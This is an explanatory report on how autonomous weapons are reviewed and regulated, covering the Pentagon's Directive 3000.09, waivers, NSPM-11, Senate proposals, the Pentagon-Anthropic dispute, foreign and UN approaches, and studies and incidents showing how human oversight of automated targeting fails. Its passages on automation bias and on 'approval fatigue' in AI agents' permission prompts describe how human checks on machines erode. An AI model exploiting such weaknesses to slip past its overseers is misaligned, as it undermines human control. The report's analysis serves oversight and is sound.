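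Three officials must approve the weapon at each stage. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises them. They have to verify the following:

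| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have confirmed this, including the interface, training and tactics |
| Limits on time and area | The weapon is designed to stay within them, or else to stop or ask for more input | No separate item |
| People and things that are not targets | The design and planned use account for risks to them | No separate item |
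| Failures and interference | The design minimises them | Protections are in place, and somebody monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and can readily understand the controls |
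| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

For weapons that use AI, the officials also check consistency with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI at both stages.

The first review mostly covers designs and plans, while the second, held before fielding, mostly covers evidence. Risk to bystanders is an explicit item only in the first review, when nobody has yet tested the finished weapon. The second covers that risk indirectly, through the legal review and through tests that should be more rigorous the worse the consequences of an unintended engagement would be.

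Neither list has a pass mark. The Directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains none itself. Under these rules, three officials could approve the gun whether its operators failed to catch one wrong target in a hundred or one in two.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also imprecise. A 2018 American government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" that can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. People can also exercise that judgment well before the weapon strikes. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to find its target after launch, when nobody can overrule it. In Horowitz's view, the commander's decision to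 authorise force and the operator's decision to launch the missile supply the human judgment that the policy requires.

That reasonably explains who is responsible for the shot, but it doesn't help estimate how often a person would stop a wrong one, because nobody can stop it after launch. An assessor who sees "appropriate human judgment: verified" on an approval form shouldn't credit the system with an operator who can intervene.

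### Waivers, and how often anyone has used the review

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this among the policy's significant loopholes. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the Directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. But the Directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last.

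The U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence act for 2026, requires the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days of issuing it. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. Congress could still learn about a weapon a month after troops began to use it.

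Little is publicly known about how often the review has happened. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had "been required to undergo the Senior Review". FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Horowitz confirmed in 2022, a decade after the first version of the Directive, that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process.

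After the 2023 update, officials disclosed even less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson repeatedly declined to discuss any particular weapon. A senior Pentagon expert said in August 2023, "We have started that [3000.09] process", but indicated that the details were classified. Officials were still saying nothing about outcomes in December 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

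There are several possible reasons why no review took place in ten years. Breaking Defense suggests that either no programme had the traits that trigger one, or those that did received waivers. Horowitz says many people in the Pentagon wrongly believed that the Directive banned autonomous weapons, so they may never have proposed any. Developers may also have kept human approval in their designs to avoid two rounds of paperwork. If so, the review requirement improved safety even though no review took place, but nobody outside the Pentagon can check whether this happened.

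Evidence on whether the U.S. review of lethal autonomous weapons ever stops one should now exist. The U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a section of the defence act for 2025, requires an annual report to the defence committees from the end of 2025 until the end of 2029. The report must list the weapons that officials have approved, exempted by waiver, begun to review or not approved. It must be unclassified, although it may have a classified annex. No such report appears to be public. Outsiders could answer the question from the four totals alone, without the names of any weapons.

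### The rewrite that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the secretary of defense to issue an updated Directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of 8 December no updated text appears to be public, so it isn't clear what, if anything, has changed. The defence committees may learn of any change before the public does, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify them within 30 days.

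Two of the memorandum's instructions could conflict when the Directive is rewritten. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean wider exemptions or a quicker review. It also requires all military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Read strictly, the second instruction is tougher than the 2023 Directive, because nobody can correct Horowitz's missile once it has left the aircraft. The drafters more likely meant correcting a system between uses. A new Directive would need to make clear which reading they intended.

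A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Hegseth in a letter that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). An enemy could also trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, mainly to get the host country to expel American forces.

Horowitz told NOTUS that the possible changes were less of a concern, because the military can be trusted to want weapons that work. Commanders certainly don't want a gun that misses drones, but they have less reason to worry about one that hits every drone and, once in several years, also hits a light aircraft.

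Pressure to move fast has grown since June. In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027.

NSPM-11 may also affect software that the Directive leaves out. It ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems, which must be consistent "to the extent appropriate" with M-25-21, the White House budget office's rules for civilian agencies. If the new policy adopts the "principal basis" test, it could cover the program that lists suspected enemy positions.

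### The Senate's proposal for supervision and records

The directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed turning much of it into law through the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's text largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft. In the text, the committee endorses autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

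The text would write the senior review into law and add more specific duties. Systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or terminate
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

It would also ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

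The effect of the duty to allow supervision depends on how it is interpreted. If it applies throughout an engagement, it would rule out the missile that nobody can recall, and perhaps some homing missiles already in service. If a commander who watches the mission from a distance counts as a supervisor, the duty would change very little. NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't define appropriate human judgment, so the argument over what the duty requires would probably continue after the bill became law.

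The proposed record-keeping could be more useful to a risk rater than the new duties. The committee wants a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Suppose it showed that the software on guns like the one at the air base had picked a wrong target 20 times, and that operators had refused 18 of those shots and approved two. Then:

operators' miss rate = wrongful shots ÷ (wrongful shots + wrong targets refused) = 2 ÷ 20 = 10%

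This figure would come from real operations, but it would still need careful interpretation. Operators would look worse than they were if busy crews didn't report the errors they caught, and better than they were if some wrong targets were never discovered.

The Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure the weapons work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A stricter legal duty would achieve little if the office had too few testers to carry it out.

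The House passed its version of the defence bill in July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on the two versions, and the House released text the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) describes them as separate versions that still differ. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones, a category that includes the gun. None of this was law on 8 December, so an assessor should check the final Act before relying on the June provisions.

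### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Companies that supply AI may set their own limits on its use. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It later asked the companies to allow their AI to be used for "all lawful purposes". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

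Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon was concerned that a supplier might try to restrict military operations. A Defense Department official later told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

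In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A district court granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court denied its request for a stay, which the Congressional Research Service describes as undoing that injunction. NSPM-11 later directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that many people see the order on contracts as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

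The two sides disagree less about the weapons than about who should decide. Amodei's objection is about reliability "today", so better test results could in principle remove it. The Pentagon already has a procedure for judging those results, and an elected government has a stronger claim than a company to decide how a country defends itself. But the company knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers do, and it has little reason to trust a review whose results aren't published. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use any such model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute has been about permission for future use.

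### How Britain, Japan and China draw the line

Britain combines a limit on autonomous weapons with a sliding scale of review. Its 2022 policy on military AI rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This limit is not entirely fixed, because someone has to decide what involvement is appropriate in each context. For uses within the limit, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936) has project teams assess the ethical risks of each use of AI and refer the more serious ones to more senior people. Each major defence organisation has a senior officer responsible for this. The rules also cover software that only makes recommendations, so the program that lists enemy positions would need an assessment in Britain even though it fires nothing.

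Japan's defence ministry published guidelines in June 2025 for research and development on equipment that uses AI. They come closest to the kind of rating that an assessor would do for the gun, and they work in three stages:

1. Officials classify the equipment as high-risk or low-risk, according to how far the AI's output affects its destructive power.
2. For high-risk equipment, they check that its use could comply with international and domestic law, and that it is not a fully autonomous lethal weapon without human involvement. A project that fails can't go ahead.
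3. They examine the technical design, including whether people stay responsible and in control, and whether the system is reliable and open to verification.

This order is sensible because a missile whose AI picks the target is rated high-risk at the first stage whether or not a person approves the shot, so a promise of human control can't exempt it from the later checks. The American flowchart starts with the human role instead, so a weapon with human approval skips the remaining steps.

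China proposed a distinction between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" autonomous weapons in a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks. It gave five characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

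Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they stay under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they can comply with the laws of war.

The wording suggests that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. If so, the ban would cover hardly anything an army would want to buy. The gun in its fully autonomous configuration would not be banned if the base could cut its power, or even if it couldn't, because the gun fires only at drones. But the gun may not count as acceptable either if nobody is in a position to suspend it. Many disputed weapons fit neither list.

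### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over the discussions in 2017. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that want a pre-emptive ban, which the United States does not support. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block a text that all the others accept.

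Many participants favour a "two-tier" approach. The first tier would prohibit weapons that nobody could use in line with the laws of war, for example because their effects are impossible to predict or limit. The second would regulate all other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets and where and how long they operate, and by specifying what people must be able to control. The group's draft text uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word campaigners want.

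The difference between "judgment" and "control" matters to governments. Horowitz writes that the United States has consistently opposed the term "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons get. A soldier who fires a homing missile at a tank has judged that the tank is a target but doesn't control the missile in flight.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a wider first tier. Since 2021 it has recommended bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on any designed to attack people. It wants limits on other autonomous weapons, including keeping them away from places where civilians are present. The gun targets drones, so the ban on weapons designed to attack people would not cover any of its four configurations. The limit on location would be a more serious obstacle to the autonomous configurations,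 because farmers and light aircraft are nearby. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, exempts a supervised gun whether it is at this base or in an empty desert.

In 2023 the convention's members asked the expert group to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to the review conference scheduled for November 2026. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross committee had called for a binding treaty by 2026. A new protocol would bind only the countries that choose to join it. By November 2024, 58 countries had endorsed an American-led declaration on responsible military AI, which has no legal force.

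### Fixed prohibitions or case-by-case rating

Supporters of fixed prohibitions distrust the people who would do the rating. A defence ministry that judges its own weapons has already paid for them, usually reviews them in secret, and may be at war when it has to decide. It can then interpret "appropriate" to suit a commander's immediate needs. A ban leaves less room for this. Soldiers, suppliers and foreign inspectors can all understand "no autonomous weapon may attack people", and a company can refuse to build such a weapon without knowing the details of a classified test. The Pentagon's record supports the complaint about secrecy, since after more than a decade the public doesn't know of any weapon that its review has approved or refused.

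The case for rating autonomous weapons starts from how enormously they differ. Horowitz argues that it is easier to show that software can recognise enemy ships or aircraft than that it can tell whether a particular person is a combatant, and that autonomy works best on "cleaner" battlefields. A single rule would treat a missile over the open ocean like a robot tank in a town. The United States argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and so spare civilians, in which case a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. CSIS adds that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from them.

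The argument about Russia supports experimenting, which the Directive already allows without senior approval, more than it supports fielding weapons without review. Whether the claim about accuracy holds depends on the weapon, and it needs test results to support it. But the point about variety is strong, and it is a problem for most attempts at a fixed rule.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a law that would guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, so that the operator doesn't simply approve whatever the system proposes. A minimum time is easy to test, which makes it a better standard than a word like "appropriate". But if eight drones approached an air base together and left the operator of its defensive gun less than three seconds for each, the gun would break the rule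 exactly when the base needed it most. The proposal therefore excludes time-critical defensive systems and lets commanders waive the rule. With those exceptions, somebody again has to judge which weapons qualify, and the operators with the least time to think lose the protection.

Blanchard, Novelli, Floridi and Taddeo (2025) set out a more systematic way to rate risk in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They adapt a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which treats the risk from a storm as the product of the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how people respond. For the gun, the hazard might be a wrongful shot, the exposure would include air traffic near the fence, and vulnerability would be high because a light aircraft has no protection. The response could reduce the risk if an operator catches the error, or increase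 it if the enemy starts sending drones along the civilian flight path.

The method then places each risk in a matrix of likelihood and severity, and compares it with what a community will tolerate. Exposure is the most valuable addition, because neither the Directive's exemptions nor the Pentagon's software matrix accounts for who is nearby. Likelihood remains a problem because nobody can calculate a failure rate for new software. Blanchard and colleagues judge it qualitatively, which avoids false precision but allows wishful thinking.

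Under one proposal, a forum of governments and other interested groups would set the tolerable level of risk, though its proponents admit that it is hard to say who makes up the relevant community. Soldiers on a base might accept a one-in-10,000 chance of a wrongful shot in each engagement because the autonomous gun protects them, but pilots who fly past it would face the risk without that benefit. An international forum would have the same problem on a larger scale, because these weapons' mistakes will often kill people in countries that did not build them.

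Most of the schemes mix the two approaches. Japan rates equipment but stops any project for a fully autonomous lethal weapon. The two-tier proposal combines a short list of bans with a long list of conditions. Even the American system, which prohibits no type of autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, keeps a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons, according to the 2022 policy that Horowitz quotes.

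A fixed prohibition makes most sense where no test could give enough confidence, or where a single mistake would do too much harm for trial and error to be acceptable. Nuclear launch clearly meets these criteria. Weapons that select which individual people to kill without human input plausibly meet them too, at least for now, because the difference between a fighter and a civilian often depends on intentions that a camera can't detect. A gun that shoots at drones doesn't meet them, so its owner has to show case by case that the operator would stop a wrongful shot.

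## Testing whether human oversight lowers the risk

The credit for human approval depends on the catch rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that the operator refuses. Suppose the gun's software proposes 1,000 engagements, and 20 of them are wrong:

| Catch rate | Wrong shots stopped | Wrong shots fired |
|---|---|---|
| No operator | 0 | 20 |
| 40% | 8 | 12 |
| 90% | 18 | 2 |

An operator who stops 90% of wrongful shots cuts their number tenfold, which would just reach the car industry's middle controllability class. If the operator stops only 40%, most wrongful shots still happen.

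An operator's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the catch rate, and can rank someone who catches no errors above someone who catches most of them. If 980 of 1,000 proposed targets are real drones, an operator who approves everything is right 98% of the time. An operator who catches 90% of the errors but also refuses one real drone in ten is right only 90% of the time.

### Whether the operator has time to look

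A simple time budget shows whether checking is possible at all:

time needed in each hour = alerts per hour × seconds needed for each alert

If an operator needs 40 seconds to check an alert carefully, 60 alerts an hour take up 2,400 of the 3,600 seconds available. At 120 alerts an hour, careful checks would take 4,800 seconds, so the operator must either hurry or leave a quarter of the alerts unchecked. The assessor should estimate the time per check by timing operators who reach the right answer, because including people who barely look would make the estimate too low.

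An operator can have enough time for an hour's alerts overall but too little during the busiest minute. Twelve alerts an hour need only 480 seconds, but if eight of them arrive together, the operator may have less than three seconds for each. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a similar problem for fighter pilots who supervise armed drones. A pilot rushing through a list of proposed targets might overlook a civilian aircraft on it.

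A workable time budget doesn't prove that operators will use the time to check. For that, there are experiments.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The most relevant recent experiment used a task much like the gun operator's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

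In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice. Across all these trials, including those where the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

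This is good news for armed forces. Military training may partly explain the result, but the experiment can't show that, because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar.

The experiment counted how often cadets changed their minds, so the 8.3% doesn't imply a catch rate of 91.7%. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft and then got advice with the same mistake had nothing to change, so the experiment didn't count this as following bad advice. At a real gun, that cadet would have approved the shot. Such cases were probably common, since cadets got only 77% of the practice rounds right, even with no time limit.

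Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure may overstate distrust of machines, because the trials appear to include those in which the person already agreed with the advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there should be about 519 trials with advice in total, and the analysis has 516. If the trials with prior agreement are included, many of the "rejections" were cadets keeping an answer that was already right.

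Cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had had "extensive testing and training" (8.5% of trials) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the label were informative, but the advice was random under both labels. Telling a gun's operators that its software has passed its tests might therefore lead them to catch a smaller share of its errors.

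The civilians came from a larger survey in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

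These percentages combine good and bad changes of mind, so they aren't error rates. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, and taking advice is fairly reasonable for somebody who can't do the task. The survey is useful evidence about who relies on a machine, and it suggests that an hour's introduction to AI could be worse than no introduction.

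### What happens when people can't check

People defer much more when they have nothing to check the advice against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone war in which each participant made 12 decisions. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

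| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers still correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants who had heard the robot disagree did worse than chance. Since the robot disagreed at random, it usually contradicted a correct answer, and participants would have done better to ignore it. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and the experimenters had reminded them that errors could kill children. The robot's appearance made little difference. People still changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements when the machine gave its verdict in a text box.

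Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military target identification. Participants could not look at the symbol again because it had disappeared. The experiment is therefore a poor model of an operator with a sharp independent camera, but a reasonable model of one whose screen shows only a red square and the word "drone".

In both this experiment and the one with cadets, people committed to an answer before hearing the machine's. The gun's operator sees the software's label first, which probably makes independent judgment harder. The base could hide the label until the operator has classified the object. Holbrook and colleagues suggest testing measures of this kind. This would add a few seconds per target, so it works better against a lone quadcopter than a swarm.

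### Experts doing their own work

Experienced specialists are better than beginners at resisting wrong advice, but they still make many errors. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

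A 2025 study of radiography, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a much smaller effect. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. These participants gave their own diagnosis first, which may explain some of the difference from the mammogram study, though the tasks also differed.

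*EduPanel* (2026) comes closest to measuring a catch rate directly, although it didn't involve weapons. Experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Weapon operators with the same rates would let through 11 of the 20 wrong shots and refuse 98 of the 980 right ones.

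The experts in *EduPanel* also often doubted an assessment without acting on the doubt. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the assessment contained a planted error, hardly more than the 17% where it was correct. An assessor who asks operators whether a target "looked odd" will therefore overestimate how well oversight works, because doubt protects the aircraft only if the operator refuses the shot.

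### What students, simulations and low stakes can show

Experiments with volunteers may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earned more by hurrying and had no stake in the answers. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when specialists did a realistic version of their own job. A soldier who could kill civilians in a small plane has a far stronger reason to look carefully than an online worker doing a survey.

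Other features of experiments make people look better at catching errors than they would be at work. The cadets needed only about 12 minutes for the whole survey and were not under fire. The advice was also wrong often enough to give them good reason to be suspicious, which an operator would not have with a gun that had been right 5,000 times. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software could therefore make fewer errors but lead the operator to catch a smaller share of them.

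Another limitation of the experiments is that they test whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether people notice a danger when the machine gives no warning.

It seems safe to conclude that people follow wrong advice often enough to matter, and that experience and independent evidence help. But the gun's risk rating shouldn't use a catch rate from a student experiment or a mammogram study, because the rates vary too much and it isn't clear whether a borrowed rate would be too high or too low.

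### Pressure, tiredness and routine

Time pressure during a shift can also weaken human oversight. An October 2025 experiment, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that people relied more on automated help when they had to match faces quickly. In earlier work that it reviews, people followed a computer's on-screen labels even after being told to ignore them. A hurried operator is therefore likely to be less accurate and less independent of the system.

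Tiredness can affect confidence before it affects performance. A 2025 study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, found that automatic cues did not help participants find more targets when they were alert. When participants were tired, their detection held up with the cues, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A gun operator near the end of a night shift might likewise be more confident about a wrong target than one who has just arrived.

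Routine can also weaken human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that two AI companies, Perplexity and Anthropic, regard "approval fatigue" as a core weakness of systems that ask permission for each action. Users get used to the prompts and start approving actions without checking them.

An assessor can't settle whether this has happened from operators' own accounts. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of 62 cadets, nobody with a robot adviser mentioned blindly following its moral advice, and several said they distrusted a computer's morals. That is believable, because people can weigh a moral argument for themselves. But an assessor can't infer from it whether the same cadets would spot a mislabelled aircraft in seven seconds.

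### The Vincennes: accurate data and a wrong decision

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard (Los Angeles Times, *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*). The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the data to the crew, but people made the decision to fire.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the decision to fire from the ship's recordings. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. An operator selected the airliner on a console but left the equipment that reads aircraft identification signals pointing at the airfield. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator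 reported an F-14 fighter.

Another crew member then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The recordings show that it climbed throughout, and was at almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit that expectation. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed on the report without checking the altitude on the console in front of him, and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

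The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the possible threat, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. The investigators concluded that if he had relied on the combat system's data alone, he might not have fired.

Several people stood between the radar and the missile, but how much safety they added depended on whether they checked independently. Three people who each miss one error in ten would together miss one in 1,000 if their checks were independent. If the second and third accept whatever the first reports, the three together still miss one in ten. An assessor who finds three signatures on a procedure should find out what each signatory looks at.

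The case gives weaker support for letting the machine decide. An automatic system programmed to fire on anything that approached and didn't answer could have killed the same people. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said its makers never advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. The chairman also doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the captain's mind, since an attacker could have been at that height too, but the regional commander thought the false report that the plane was descending might have been pivotal.

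### The Patriots: trained to trust the software

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, according to FlightGlobal.

The battery misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery was following its self-defence rules and that a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment contributed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American investigation found no negligence by the battery's crew, who had acted within their procedures. The two airmen died even though the operators followed their training, so predicting that operators will follow their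 training is not enough to show that the risk is low.

The training was part of the problem. The Defense Science Board (2005) described the Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and wrote that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

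That training suited a war with many incoming missiles. In this war, the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If, for illustration, the software had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so 82% of its alarms would have been false. Even when software is right about friendly aircraft 99.9% of the time, operators can be wrong to trust most of its alarms.

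The same arithmetic applies at the air base if light aircraft pass every few minutes and hostile drones come twice a year. The assessor needs to know what share of the gun's proposals will be wrong at this site, and can't get that from the classifier's accuracy in the laboratory.

### The Uber test car: nobody watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives the sequence in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

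| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 19 minutes | The car started driving itself |
| 5.6 seconds | Its sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software never correctly classified her or predicted her path |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up from the area where her phone lay |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

The car had been travelling at 45 mph and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a machine that seems to be working well.

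The aircraft experiments couldn't test this type of failure. Nothing prompted the operator to make a decision, so the safeguard depended on unbroken attention along a route the car was driving for the second time that evening. A person supervising a gun also has to stay constantly attentive, perhaps for months between attacks.

Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber's system would not brake hard in an emergency to soften a crash, because the design relied on the operator to step in. A risk assessment that counted the operator as a reliable safeguard would have made those decisions look harmless. The NTSB criticised the company for failing to recognise and control the risk of operator complacency.

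### When a person makes the system more dangerous

Some defences have to act faster than people can. If a rocket will hit the barracks eight seconds after the radar detects it, and a careful decision takes ten, an operator who must approve the response will either do so without careful thought or decide too late. The Patriot's automation also did its main job, which was to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control but accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design.

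People also kill the wrong targets when they choose them without software. Holbrook and colleagues point out that American drone strikes have killed hundreds of civilians by official counts and possibly thousands by independent ones, and that human bias presumably caused some of those deaths. If software identifies targets better than people do, a person who overrules it could increase the risk.

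An operator who stops most of the gun's wrongful shots can still increase the total by firing at the wrong objects. Suppose the operator stops 18 of the gun's 20 wrongful shots, but can also fire by hand at objects that the software has ruled out as targets. If 20,000 such birds, aircraft and stray balloons pass and the operator mistakenly fires at one in 1,000 of them, that adds 20 wrongful shots. The total is then 22, compared with 20 if the gun had worked alone.

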